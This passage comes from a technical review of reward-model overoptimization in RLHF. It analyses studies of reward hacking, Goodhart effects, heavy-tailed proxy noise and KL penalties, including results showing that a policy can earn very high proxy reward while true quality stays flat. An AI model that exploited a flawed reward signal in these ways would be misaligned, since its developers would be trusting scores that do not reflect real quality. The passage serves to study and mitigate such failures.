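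The paper cites Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper for the name and the taxonomy. It also cites Goodhart's 1975 paper, Campbell's work and a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, which it credits with the modern wording of the law. Its reference list has no work on regression to the mean, the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. To reach Smith and Winkler through the citations, a reader would have to go from the 2018 paper to Garrabrant's forum post and follow a link there.

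### What follows from the decline

Independent normal noise cannot make the gold reward fall, so Gao and colleagues took the decline as a sign that the noise violated the lemma's assumptions or that other kinds of Goodhart contributed to it.

For bounded noise, the lemma alone doesn't settle the matter, because its error term could hide a fall. The companion result to Tweedie's formula fills the gap. It usually assumes normal noise, but here the gold reward is normal and the noise may not be. Exchanging their roles gives the rate at which the expected gold reward changes with the score:

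rate = 1 − (variance of the noise given the score)/σ²

Noise that stays within δ of its mean has a variance of at most δ², so the rate is positive whenever δ is less than the standard deviation of the gold reward. Larger noise can make the rate negative. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the noise is either +10 or −10 and the true value has variance 1. When the score is near zero, the sign of the noise is uncertain, and the expected true value falls steeply as the score rises from just below zero to just above it.

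The decline therefore rules out small or normal independent noise as the only cause, but does not identify the cause. Gao and colleagues held extremal Goodhart mainly responsible. They illustrate it with a proxy that learns from its training data that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. The example is realistic, since they had seen models produce very long answers in other experiments. But they did not measure how the proxies' errors were distributed, and heavy-tailed or unequal noise could also make the gold reward fall.

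### What the gap between the slopes measures

Gao and colleagues also proposed a way to measure regressional Goodhart. The proxy scores seemed to rise roughly linearly with d. The gold score has a linear term with slope α and a downward-bending term that depends on β. They suggested that the difference between the proxy score's slope and α measures regressional Goodhart, while β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart.

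This matches the normal model, in which proxy and gold scores rise along two nearly straight lines with different slopes. The data fit the model less well, and Gao and colleagues report that they could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. Under best-of-n, the proxy scores looked straight but curved slightly downward, and a linear fit worked poorly. In the normal model, they would curve slightly upward, because the ratio of Mₙ to d increases with n. If the slope of the proxy score changes with d, the size of the gap depends on where one measures it.

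A further problem for reinforcement learning is that the percentage gap between α and the proxy's slope depends on the unit of KL divergence. In the formula d(α − β log d), α is the gold score at d = 1, and changing the unit moves that point. Suppose that α is 1, β is 0.3 and the proxy's slope is 1.2, all measured in nats. α is then 17% below the proxy's slope. If we measure the same curve in bits, α becomes 0.88 and the proxy's slope 1.00, so the gap is 12%. For best-of-n, α is the slope at the origin, and changing the unit rescales it along with the proxy's slope, so the percentage stays the same.

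Even for best-of-n, the gap would not measure only noise. Suppose answer length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be longer. A proxy that rewards length would then favour padding, which adds nothing to quality. This is causal Goodhart in the taxonomy, and Gao and colleagues say it would look similar to regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

### Classical and Berkson error

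The slope gap also depends on what kind of error a reward model makes. The lemma assumes what statisticians call *classical error*, in which the measurement equals the true value plus independent noise. In *Berkson error*, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the true value equals the measurement plus independent noise:

classical: proxy = true value + noise

Berkson: true value = proxy + noise

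*Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) gives an example from occupational health. Researchers who cannot measure each worker's exposure to a chemical may assign every worker the average for their job. Individual exposures vary around this average, so the assigned figure is right on average for the workers who receive it. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) notes that the measurement has a larger variance than the true value under classical error, and that the reverse is true under Berkson error.

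Under Berkson error, the noise is independent of the score, so choosing the highest score does not produce an expected overestimate. Shrinkage turns classical error into Berkson error, as it does for the scores in the best-of-100 example. *A Bayesian Spatial Berkson error approach to estimate small area opioid mortality* (2023) makes this conversion with Bayes' theorem and the same factor b.

Multiplying a proxy's scores by a constant can therefore create or remove a gap between its slope and the gold score's without changing which answer wins. The gap shows how far the scores are from being correctly scaled predictions, but it gives no information about the shortfall.

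A trained reward model probably makes both Berkson and classical errors. Suppose the quality of an answer is the sum of its accuracy and its tone, each with a variance of 0.5, and a small proxy can detect only accuracy. Tone then adds Berkson error, because it affects the true value but not the score. Suppose the proxy also gives higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature, such as semicolons, because the better answers in its training data happened to contain more of them. This adds classical error. If that error has a variance of 0.25 and all the components are independent and normal, the answer with the highest score out of 100 has an expected score of 2.17 and an expected quality of 1.45. The overestimate of 0.72 comes entirely from the semicolons, while both flaws contribute to the shortfall of 1.06 from the expected quality of the best answer available. Multiplying the scores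 by 2/3 removes the overestimate but doesn't change the shortfall.

Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies in roughly this way when they matched each proxy's probabilities to the gold model's. With normal errors, this should leave little or no overestimate on the starting model's answers. It might even leave a slight underestimate, because unseen differences between answers pull the true probabilities toward 50%, which makes the fitted constant a little too small. A large gap after rescaling would therefore be hard to explain by the lemma's noise. This argument assumes that the gold and proxy scores are in the same units, which the paper's description of its scaling leaves in some doubt.

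To test directly which kind of error dominates, one can fit a line that predicts the gold score from the proxy score, using unselected answers from the starting model. A slope of 1 means the proxy scores are correctly scaled on average, as under Berkson error, and a slope below 1 means they are too spread out, as under classical error. Gao and colleagues do not report this slope.

A slope of 1 would still not guarantee that the highest scores are accurate. Under best-of-n, every candidate comes from the starting model, so a proxy that was right on average at every score for each prompt would produce no expected overestimate, however large n became. But the best of 60,000 answers falls in a range of scores that is rare in the training data. The 90,000 training comparisons contain 180,000 answers, so only about three of them would rank in the top 1 in 60,000 for their prompts. A single scaling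 constant depends almost entirely on the ordinary answers and can be badly wrong for these few. Reinforcement learning has the further problem of producing answers that the starting model would almost never write.

Aouad and colleagues study a theoretical model with an ideal proxy, a posterior mean like the one Smith and Winkler recommended. The proxy's score for an answer is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. They prove that the expected gold reward then equals the expected proxy score for any selection method that uses only the comparisons and the prompt. In this model, more optimization cannot reduce the expected gold reward, and the gains level off when the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are better.

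### Whether repeated training removes the regressional part

Developers often train in rounds. They optimize against a reward model for a while, collect new comparisons on the resulting answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict the effect. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so k rounds of length d/k cover a total distance of d. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and all k together gain

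d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit over a single round is βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, a single round ends just short of its peak with a gold score of 3.1, while four rounds of distance 2.5 each would reach 7.3. The formula also predicts unlimited gains as the same distance is split into more rounds, because the curve is infinitely steep at zero. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail below some minimum distance.

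Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that repeated training does not affect any Goodhart effect captured by α, such as the regressional kind. This follows from their assumption that α is constant, so it does not show that new comparisons leave the noise unchanged. If each new reward model also learns from the earlier comparisons, it has more data, so its scores should be less noisy. In the normal model, b would then increase, and the gold score would rise faster from the start.

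In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 7B gold model, proxies of 70M and 160M, and a 410M language model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at high KL divergence. By the fourth, it stayed positive with every method they tested for combining the comparisons, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in the last. The reward models became more accurate from round to round, so the assumption of constant coefficients did not hold.

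Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, which kept the amount of data fixed, also improved greatly on the first round. Some of the benefit therefore came from comparing the kinds of answer the optimized model was now producing, which should mainly reduce extremal failures. Keeping the old comparisons helped further, which is consistent with less noise, but Wolf and colleagues did not fit α and β and so did not measure the two effects separately.

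The best results also came from restarting the language model from its original version in every round. Gao and colleagues' formula instead describes training in which each round continues from where the last one stopped. When Wolf and colleagues trained the model this way, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover in the third or fourth, even with a new reward model each time.

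## Later work on the noise model: reward-model accuracy and heavy tails

Developers rarely know how noisy a reward model is, but they usually know its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used the 2022 lemma to connect accuracy with overoptimization, then checked the connection in experiments. They kept the assumption of normal noise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) dropped that assumption and found that independent noise with frequent enough extreme values can undo all the benefit of selection.

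### From accuracy to the shrinkage factor

Wen and colleagues assume that true values and noise are both normal. Take two answers drawn independently, and let D be the difference between their true values and N the difference between their errors. The proxy ranks the pair correctly if D and D + N have the same sign. If f is the density of D and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single score, then

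accuracy = 1 − 2 ∫ f(x) Φ(−x / (√2 σ)) dx, for x from 0 to infinity

The integral adds up the cases in which the first answer is better by x but the noise reverses the order. The factor of 2 covers the cases in which the second answer is better. The equation has a simple solution, although Wen and colleagues considered it too complex to solve analytically and evaluated it numerically.

Divide D and N by their standard deviations and plot them as the coordinates of a point. The cloud of possible points is circular, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The true order of the answers changes at the line D = 0, and the proxy's order changes at the line D + N = 0. The angle between these lines has a cosine of √b, where b is the shrinkage factor. The two orders disagree in the two opposite wedges between the lines, so

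accuracy = 1 − arccos(√b) / π

With equal variances, the angle is 45 degrees, the wedges cover a quarter of the circle, and the accuracy is 75%. W. F. Sheppard published the underlying result on pairs of normal variables in 1899.

Wen and colleagues define the "degree of overoptimization" as the expected gold reward of the optimized model divided by its expected proxy reward. This ratio equals b by the shrinkage formula, which they take from Gao and colleagues. The name is confusing because a ratio of 1 means there is no overestimate. The ratio also does not measure a decline in gold reward, which the normal model rules out.

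In their experiments, they used a different measure, the *normalised drop ratio*, which is the gain in gold reward from optimizing against the proxy divided by the gain from optimizing against the gold model. They call this a measure of regret, although higher values are better. Under best-of-n in the normal model, the ratio equals √b for any n, because the winner's true value is on average √b times that of the best answer available. The table shows what accuracy implies for both quantities.

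| Accuracy | Gold reward as a share of proxy reward (b) | Normalised drop ratio (√b) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If the model were right, a developer could read the expected shortfall directly from the accuracy.

### Ten reward models with mislabelled data

To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on about 112,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on the answer pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They then optimized a language model against the proxy on RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts,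 by best-of-n with n up to 1,280 and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

Proxies with higher accuracy generally led to better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and the drop ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy could produce models of quite different quality. When Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the estimated ratio of gold to proxy reward, some points lay well off the predicted curve.

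The test pairs may be partly responsible. The formula assumes that the pairs come from the same distribution as the answers the proxy chooses among, but other models wrote the answers in RewardBench. However, when Wen and colleagues used answers from the model they were optimizing, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only slightly, to 0.65, for reinforcement learning.

Their method of estimating the ratio may also have moved points off the curve. They describe normalizing the scores first, and if that gave both models' scores the same variance, the normal model predicts √b, not b. A proxy with 75% accuracy should then have a ratio of 0.71, and would appear to do better than the predicted 0.50.

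The drop ratios are harder to reconcile with the normal model. If two models' scores are jointly normal, the drop ratio under best-of-n is their correlation, so it should not matter which serves as the gold model. Accuracy was symmetric in this way, but Wen and colleagues saw no obvious symmetry in the drop ratios.

They illustrate the difference with two choices of gold model. With the model trained on correct labels as gold, gold reward hardly dropped as selection got stronger, whichever proxy they used. With the model trained on 15% flipped labels as gold, gold reward clearly declined for almost every proxy. Both cases include the pairing of these two models, with the roles swapped, so the proxy's accuracy against the gold model is the same in each.

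Wen and colleagues conclude that regressional Goodhart dominates in the first case and that other kinds of Goodhart contribute in the second. The second conclusion is better supported. In the first case, the absence of a decline is compatible with normal noise, but the test went only to 6.2 nats (1,280 answers). Coste and colleagues, who also trained on accurate labels, had trouble finding a decline even at 8.4 nats. In the second case, the gold model was trained on wrong labels and made errors of its own. Errors independent of the proxy's scores would add scatter but not cause a decline. The two models' scores must therefore have differed systematically on high-scoring answers, and a better judge might sometimes have agreed with the proxy.

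Scoring five answers per prompt and comparing the two models' full rankings gave a measure that correlated slightly more strongly with the drop ratio than accuracy on single pairs did. The correlation rose from about 0.64 to as much as 0.68 for best-of-n and 0.69 for reinforcement learning. The most informative test pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer and a middling one for reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder.

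Calibration error, which measures whether score differences translate into correct probabilities, hardly predicted the drop ratio, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This is unsurprising, because rescaling a proxy's scores changes its calibration but not the answer it selects.

Wen and colleagues take the name "regressional Goodhart" from Manheim and Garrabrant and call the effect the most fundamental and unavoidable kind of Goodhart. They cite Goodhart's own work but nothing on regression to the mean, auctions or decision analysis.

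### Equal accuracy with different noise

Wen and colleagues attributed the outliers to other kinds of Goodhart, but accuracy can mislead even when the noise is independent of the true value. Suppose the true value V is standard normal, and a proxy scores 90% of answers perfectly, 5% too high by 20 points and 5% too low by 20 points, with the errors assigned at random. The proxy ranks two answers correctly if they have the same error, and about half the time if their errors differ, so its accuracy is about 91%.

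A proxy with normal noise and the same accuracy would select an answer with an expected true value of 2.40 from 100 candidates, close to the 2.51 expected for the best candidate. The proxy with occasional large errors would select one with an expected true value of only 1.09, because its errors add 20 points to the scores of about five of the 100 answers, and the winner is almost always the best of those five.

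A reward model's accuracy depends mostly on how it ranks ordinary pairs of answers, while best-of-n depends on the few answers it scores highest. Two proxies with similar accuracy can therefore produce very different results under best-of-n.

### Why heavy-tailed noise cancels the benefit

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Incomes and city sizes are common examples. Normal distributions are light-tailed because their extreme values become rare much faster.

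Kwa and colleagues study a chooser who accepts any option whose score U = V + X is at least t, where X is the noise. Their theorem has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. If two independent draws of X have a large sum, this is almost always because one of them is large. Formally, the probability that the sum exceeds x, divided by the probability that a single draw does, approaches 2 as x grows.
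- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X. For some power p greater than 1, tᵖ times P(V > t)/P(X > t) must approach zero.

The expected true value of the accepted options then returns to the average of all options as t increases. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though selection leaves the chooser no worse off than picking at random would.

An option with true value v passes a threshold t only if its noise is at least t − v. When the noise is subexponential and t is high enough, noise above t − v is hardly more likely than noise above t, so an option worth 2 has almost the same chance of passing as an option worth 0. If all ordinary options have the same chance, the ones that pass are a random sample of them, and their average true value is the same as the average before selection.

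Only options with true values close to t could change this result, because they need little noise to reach t. The last condition makes them too rare to matter. Each could add about t to the total, so their share of the accepted options must shrink faster than 1/t, which is why p must be greater than 1.

With normal noise of variance 1, by contrast, an option worth 2 is roughly e²ᵗ times as likely to pass the threshold t as an option worth 0, apart from a constant factor. This advantage grows with the threshold, so selection keeps favouring better options.

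We can compare several kinds of noise by exchanging the roles of true value and noise in Tweedie's formula. If V is standard normal and p is the density of the scores, then for any independent noise

E[V | U = u] = −(slope of log p at u)

The table shows this for three noise distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The exponential noise is two-sided, so its density falls exponentially in both directions. The heavy-tailed noise has a density proportional to 1/(1 + z²)².

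| Score | Expected true value, normal noise | Expected true value, exponential noise | Expected true value, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

The shrinkage factor is 1/2 in all three cases because it depends only on the variances. At scores of 2 or 3 the columns are similar, so someone who had seen only those scores could easily mistake one kind of noise for another. At higher scores, the expected true value keeps rising with normal noise, levels off with exponential noise, and falls back toward zero with heavy-tailed noise. With heavy-tailed noise, about one option in 4,500 scores above 10, so a large best-of-n search would often select one.

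Independent noise alone causes this decline. The decline fits Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional Goodhart, but not Garrabrant's description of the effect as benign. His advice to choose the option with the highest proxy value also fails here, because a chooser who knew the noise distribution would prefer a score of 3 to a score of 10.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. When the true value V is independent of the noise X and has a finite mean but no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit if the probability that X exceeds t + 1, divided by the probability that it exceeds t, approaches zero as t grows. Normal noise meets this condition on X, but exponential noise does not. They say the result generalizes a consequence of Gao and colleagues' lemma, which they call the "Regressional Goodhart Identity".

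Both results require independence, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably violated in practice. Without independence, a more accurate proxy can give worse results under strong selection. If V is standard normal and the noise is normal with variance 4 for every option, the shrinkage factor is 1/5 and the expected true value rises without limit as the score increases. Now suppose that the proxy measures every option with a true value above 1 or below −1 perfectly, and that the noise is unchanged for the rest. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the options that still have noise, so the expected true value of the accepted options never rises far above 1 and approaches 1 at very high thresholds.

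### The same mathematics in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians had studied the effect as a question about outliers. Philip Dawid, in *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations* (1973), asked what a Bayesian should conclude about an unknown quantity when a measurement of it is extremely far from what the prior predicts. He gave conditions on the tails of the prior and of the measurement error under which the measurement loses its influence as it becomes more extreme, and the posterior returns to the prior. Anthony O'Hagan, in *On Outlier Rejection Phenomena in Bayes Inference* (1979), distinguished error distributions that lead to this kind of rejection, such as the heavy-tailed Student's t, from those that do not, such as the normal.

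With the distribution of true values as the prior and a proxy score as the measurement, this is the behaviour in the last column of the table. Dawid considered a measurement of exactly u, whereas Kwa and colleagues considered all scores of at least t. Where Dawid's result holds, theirs follows, because the average true value above a threshold is an average over the individual scores above it. The 2024 theorem sets conditions on tail probabilities rather than densities, so it also covers noise without a smooth density.

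Statisticians saw this as useful, since a Bayesian estimate of a single quantity then ignores a wild measurement. AI researchers saw a problem for anyone who selects by the raw score, because that person seeks out wild measurements and gets an average option. Ranking the options by posterior mean instead would place the score of 10 below the score of 3 and reduce both the shortfall and the overestimate. But this requires knowing how heavy the tails of the noise are, which is hard to learn from ordinary scores.

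Kwa and colleagues cite a 2013 text by Wierman for the behaviour of heavy-tailed sums, but they do not mention Dawid or O'Hagan where they state and discuss the theorems. Thomas and Kwa had published the threshold results in forum posts in 2023. In those posts they treated the problem as a case of regressional Goodhart and referred readers to Garrabrant's taxonomy, Lewis's essay and Yudkowsky's article on Goodhart's curse.

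### Why a KL penalty does not prevent it

Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract from the proxy reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. They hope that keeping the model close to its starting point will prevent it from exploiting the proxy's worst errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence does not prevent this when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target M and any limit ε > 0, some model has an average proxy score above M and a KL divergence below ε.

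Their proof raises the probability of answers scoring above t to c/t and leaves the rest almost unchanged. This adds about c to the average score. If q is the original probability of such answers, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log((c/t)/q)

For heavy-tailed scores, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases. If q = 1/t³ and c = 10, then at t = 1,000 the model must give such an answer 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, which produces a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. For a standard normal score, log(1/q) grows like t²/2, so the divergence rises with t and the method fails.

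They also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the divergence is small. If true values are light-tailed and the noise is heavy-tailed, a model can therefore earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its answers remain no better than those of the starting model. This result does not require the noise to be independent of the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same results, calls independence the weakest assumption of the earlier work. It adds that if the true value is also heavy-tailed, there is no guarantee, and the expected true value could fall without limit.

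Kwa and colleagues prove that when the noise is independent and both quantities are light-tailed, the expected true value of the optimal model grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided true values have no upper limit. The case of normal distributions shows why. The optimal model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(U/β) and rescales. Since U = V + X, this factor is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), and because X is independent of V, the second part has no effect on the distribution of V. The true value therefore rises just as it would if the developer had optimized V directly with the same β, although the noise adds to the proxy score and the KL divergence.

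The theorem on heavy tails shows that bad models with high scores exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues expect that when developers subtract a fixed multiple of the divergence from the reward, the reward and the divergence will more likely grow together, which might still increase the true value. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed level. The easiest way for a model to raise its score could then be to make rare exploits more extreme while its other answers get worse. They give a plausible argument for this but no proof. A bounded or light-tailed reward would prevent the problem.

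### Tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues could not observe the noise in real reward models, so they examined the scores instead. If V and X are independent and the scores are light-tailed, the noise should be light-tailed too. They tested two reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 short texts generated by a Llama chat model.

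Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the generated texts looked approximately normal. One plot of Starling's scores for random tokens contained an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but a standard estimator of tail weight was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues relied more on the generated texts because developers start from a trained language model rather than random tokens.

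Sampling gives little information about texts much rarer than one in 16,000, so they also used an optimization method to search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would almost never write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. Ordinary selection raises the average score far more at the same divergence.

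These tests give some evidence against heavy tails in two reward models that are small by current standards. They do not rule out rare errors that a more efficient search would find. Any real model with a limited answer length has bounded scores, so in practice it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that optimization can reach.

If the reward models Gao and colleagues used give scores like those Kwa and colleagues measured, the decline Gao and colleagues observed is more likely to come from errors that depend on the answer's quality or style than from independent heavy-tailed noise. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training against imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

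### Two treatments from 2026

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey the field for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call the problem "reward hacking" and describe it as decision-making with a misspecified model. They compare it with adaptive data analysis and selective inference, the branch of statistics for drawing valid conclusions about quantities chosen after seeing the data. They cite Gao and colleagues but do not mention Goodhart's law, regression to the mean, the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

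Liu and colleagues write the true utility as the reward model's score plus an error, so the score is too high when the error is negative. Yet they warn about answers with a large positive error, which fits the opposite convention, where the score is the true utility plus an error. Their equation also has the form of Berkson error, so the overestimate they warn about can arise only if the error depends on the score.

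The second text, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), comes closer to the distinctions that decision analysts make. Afrin and Shihab study a panel of reward models or language-model judges whose average score is used to select the best of K answers. They separately bound "selected overstatement" and "target-quality regret", which correspond to the overestimate and the shortfall.

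If J judges have errors of variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their mean score has variance

v = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5σ². In the best-of-100 example, averaging five such judges would lower the overestimate from 1.77 to 1.19 and the shortfall from 0.73 to 0.53.

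If the judges overrate every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the same answer still wins, as with the shared errors in Smith and Winkler's example. The harmful errors are those that the judges share but that vary from answer to answer, such as a common preference for long answers. Averaging the scores does not remove these errors, and they do not show up as disagreement among the judges. An answer that every judge overrates by the same amount gets the scores it would get if it were that much better, so detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality.

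Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v log K) plus the error common to all answers to the prompt. The expected shortfall is at most twice this square root. These bounds hold even when errors depend on quality, but they are loose when errors are independent of it. With one judge, a noise variance of 1 and 100 answers, the bounds are 3.03 for the overestimate and 6.07 for the shortfall, while the actual values are 1.77 and 0.73.

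Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges on school mathematics problems, with up to 32 answers per problem from a small language model. Compared with single judges, the full panel reduced the overestimate by 0.107 on their scale and raised the share of selected answers that were correct by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8). This second gain is uncertain partly because only 41% of the problems had any correct answer to select. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores selected clearly better answers than the plain average. In another test, a panel of four judges from three model families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges because their errors were correlated.

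Afrin and Shihab cite Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling for the variance formula and a textbook on extreme values for the growth of the largest error. They cite Gao and colleagues on overoptimization, but not the Goodhart taxonomy or any work on the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

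## Best-of-n sampling described as a winner's curse

Afrin and Shihab bounded the overestimate and the shortfall without using any of the older names. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues applied the auction researchers' term, "winner's curse", to the third quantity, the decline. They warn that best-of-n becomes more prone to the curse as n grows. They have in mind a curve where the true reward of the chosen answer rises to a peak, which they call the *hacking threshold*, and then falls. But the classical winner's curse is an overestimate, and under independent normal noise it occurs without any fall in true value.

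### Five sources on auctions

Khalaf and colleagues trace the term to auctions and cite five works for it. The first two are Capen, Clapp and Campbell's original finding about oil leases and Bazerman and Samuelson's experiment with jars of coins. In the third, "In search of the winner's curse" (1984), James Cox and Mark Isaac argued that rational bidders would allow for the curse and so avoid it. Thaler's 1988 survey builds on that argument by reviewing evidence of the curse in real markets, which is a puzzle for economics if rational bidders avoid it. The fifth work is a book by Thaler, named after the curse, that collects his columns on this and other economic anomalies.

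In the auctions these works describe, the number of bidders doesn't affect what the item is worth, though more bidders can make the winner's estimate less accurate.

The paper's 76 references include Goodhart's own work, Gao and colleagues, Kwa and colleagues, and a 2024 paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang on Goodhart's law. They do not include the Goodhart taxonomy or Smith and Winkler, although Smith and Winkler's decision maker is a closer match for best-of-n than a bidder is.

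### The theorem about a single turning point

Khalaf and colleagues describe each answer by its proxy rank u, from 0 to 1, and write r(u) for the true reward at that rank. Best-of-n then has an expected true reward of

R(n) = ∫ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

Their main theorem says that R either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. It covers any selection method with a single strength setting, under three conditions:

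- Stronger selection always favours higher ranks. For best-of-n, the density at n₂ divided by the density at a smaller n₁ is proportional to u to the power n₂ − n₁, which rises with u.
- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting is continuous in u and rises with it. For best-of-n this rate is 1/n + log u.
- The true reward is bounded. Adding a constant then makes it non-negative, as the proof requires.

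They distinguish four possible shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall ("reward hacking"), and a fall followed by a rise ("reward grokking").

The conditions are too weak for the conclusion. Suppose right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. The right answers are those in the top 0.01% by proxy score, and those below the top 1% but within the top 30%. A random answer is right 29% of the time. The best of 10 is right 88% of the time, the best of 1,000 only about 10%, and the best of 100,000 almost always. The curve rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points, although best-of-n meets every condition. The error is in the proof, which applies Samuel Karlin's theorem about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign to a function that changes with n.

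For best-of-n, the result holds if r(u) itself has at most one turning point. This is a reasonable assumption for a proxy that is informative up to some score and misleading beyond it, but it needs to be checked for the reward model being used.

The theorem also shows how much the meaning of the borrowed name has changed. Smith and Winkler's readers would recognise the normal model as a case of the curse. But the average true value in that model rises with the score at every rank, so under the theorem it counts as steady improvement, not reward hacking.

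### HedgeTune step by step

Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called HedgeTune for finding the peak. It needs a set of answers with both a proxy score and a true score. The true scores can come from a language-model judge or a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. The developer collects the true scores once and does not need access to the language model's internal probabilities.

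1. Replace each proxy score with its rank among the collected answers, from 0 to 1.
2. Write down the slope of R(n), using the true scores at those ranks as r(u).
3. Find the n at which the slope is zero, by a standard numerical search, and round it to a whole number.

For best-of-n, the equation in the third step is

∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative below, so raising n makes answers above that rank more common and answers below it less common. At the peak, the gains and losses from this shift cancel.

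The toy example has r(u) proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. True reward peaks at u = 12/13, about the 92nd percentile of the proxy, and the very highest-scoring answers are worthless. The expected true reward for the best of n answers is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks at n = √156, about 12.5. It rises from 0.19 for a single answer to 0.68 for the best of 12 or 13 (an exact tie), then falls to 0.32 for the best of 80.

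A developer can apply the same idea to two variants of best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities that increase with the proxy score. A temperature controls how strongly they increase, from a random pick to ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson count, and takes the highest-scoring one. The average of that count can be any positive number, so the developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly instead of in whole steps. For a given average proxy rank, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson from the starting model is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible. The theorem does not cover the temperature in soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that the right temperature is harder to find.

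The size of the calibration set limits how large an n the method can assess. At n = 100, about 63% of winners come from the top 1% of ranks, and a set of 1,000 answers has only ten answers there. The chosen n is also the highest point on an estimated curve, so if the developer reports its expected reward from the same data, the classical winner's curse will tend to make that figure slightly too high.

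### Experiments on summaries and instructions

In a first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built the failure into the proxy. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the researchers treated a reward model's scores for these summaries as the true scores. The proxy score equaled the true score except among the best summaries, where it fell as the true score rose. The researchers varied the affected share from the top 20% to the top 5% and measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10%.

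This success rate rose and then fell with n, and HedgeTune located the peak. When the proxy was wrong only for the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from n ≈ 50 onward, where n is already too large for ordinary best-of-n. In the paper's later experiment, tuned soft best-of-n only matched the maximum that ordinary best-of-n reached at its best n, so its main benefit was that the reward stayed nearly flat as n increased further.

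That later experiment used trained proxies and followed the design of Coste and colleagues. A 1.4-billion-parameter model had written 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, and repeated each combination with four random seeds. They then scored the answers to 800 prompts.

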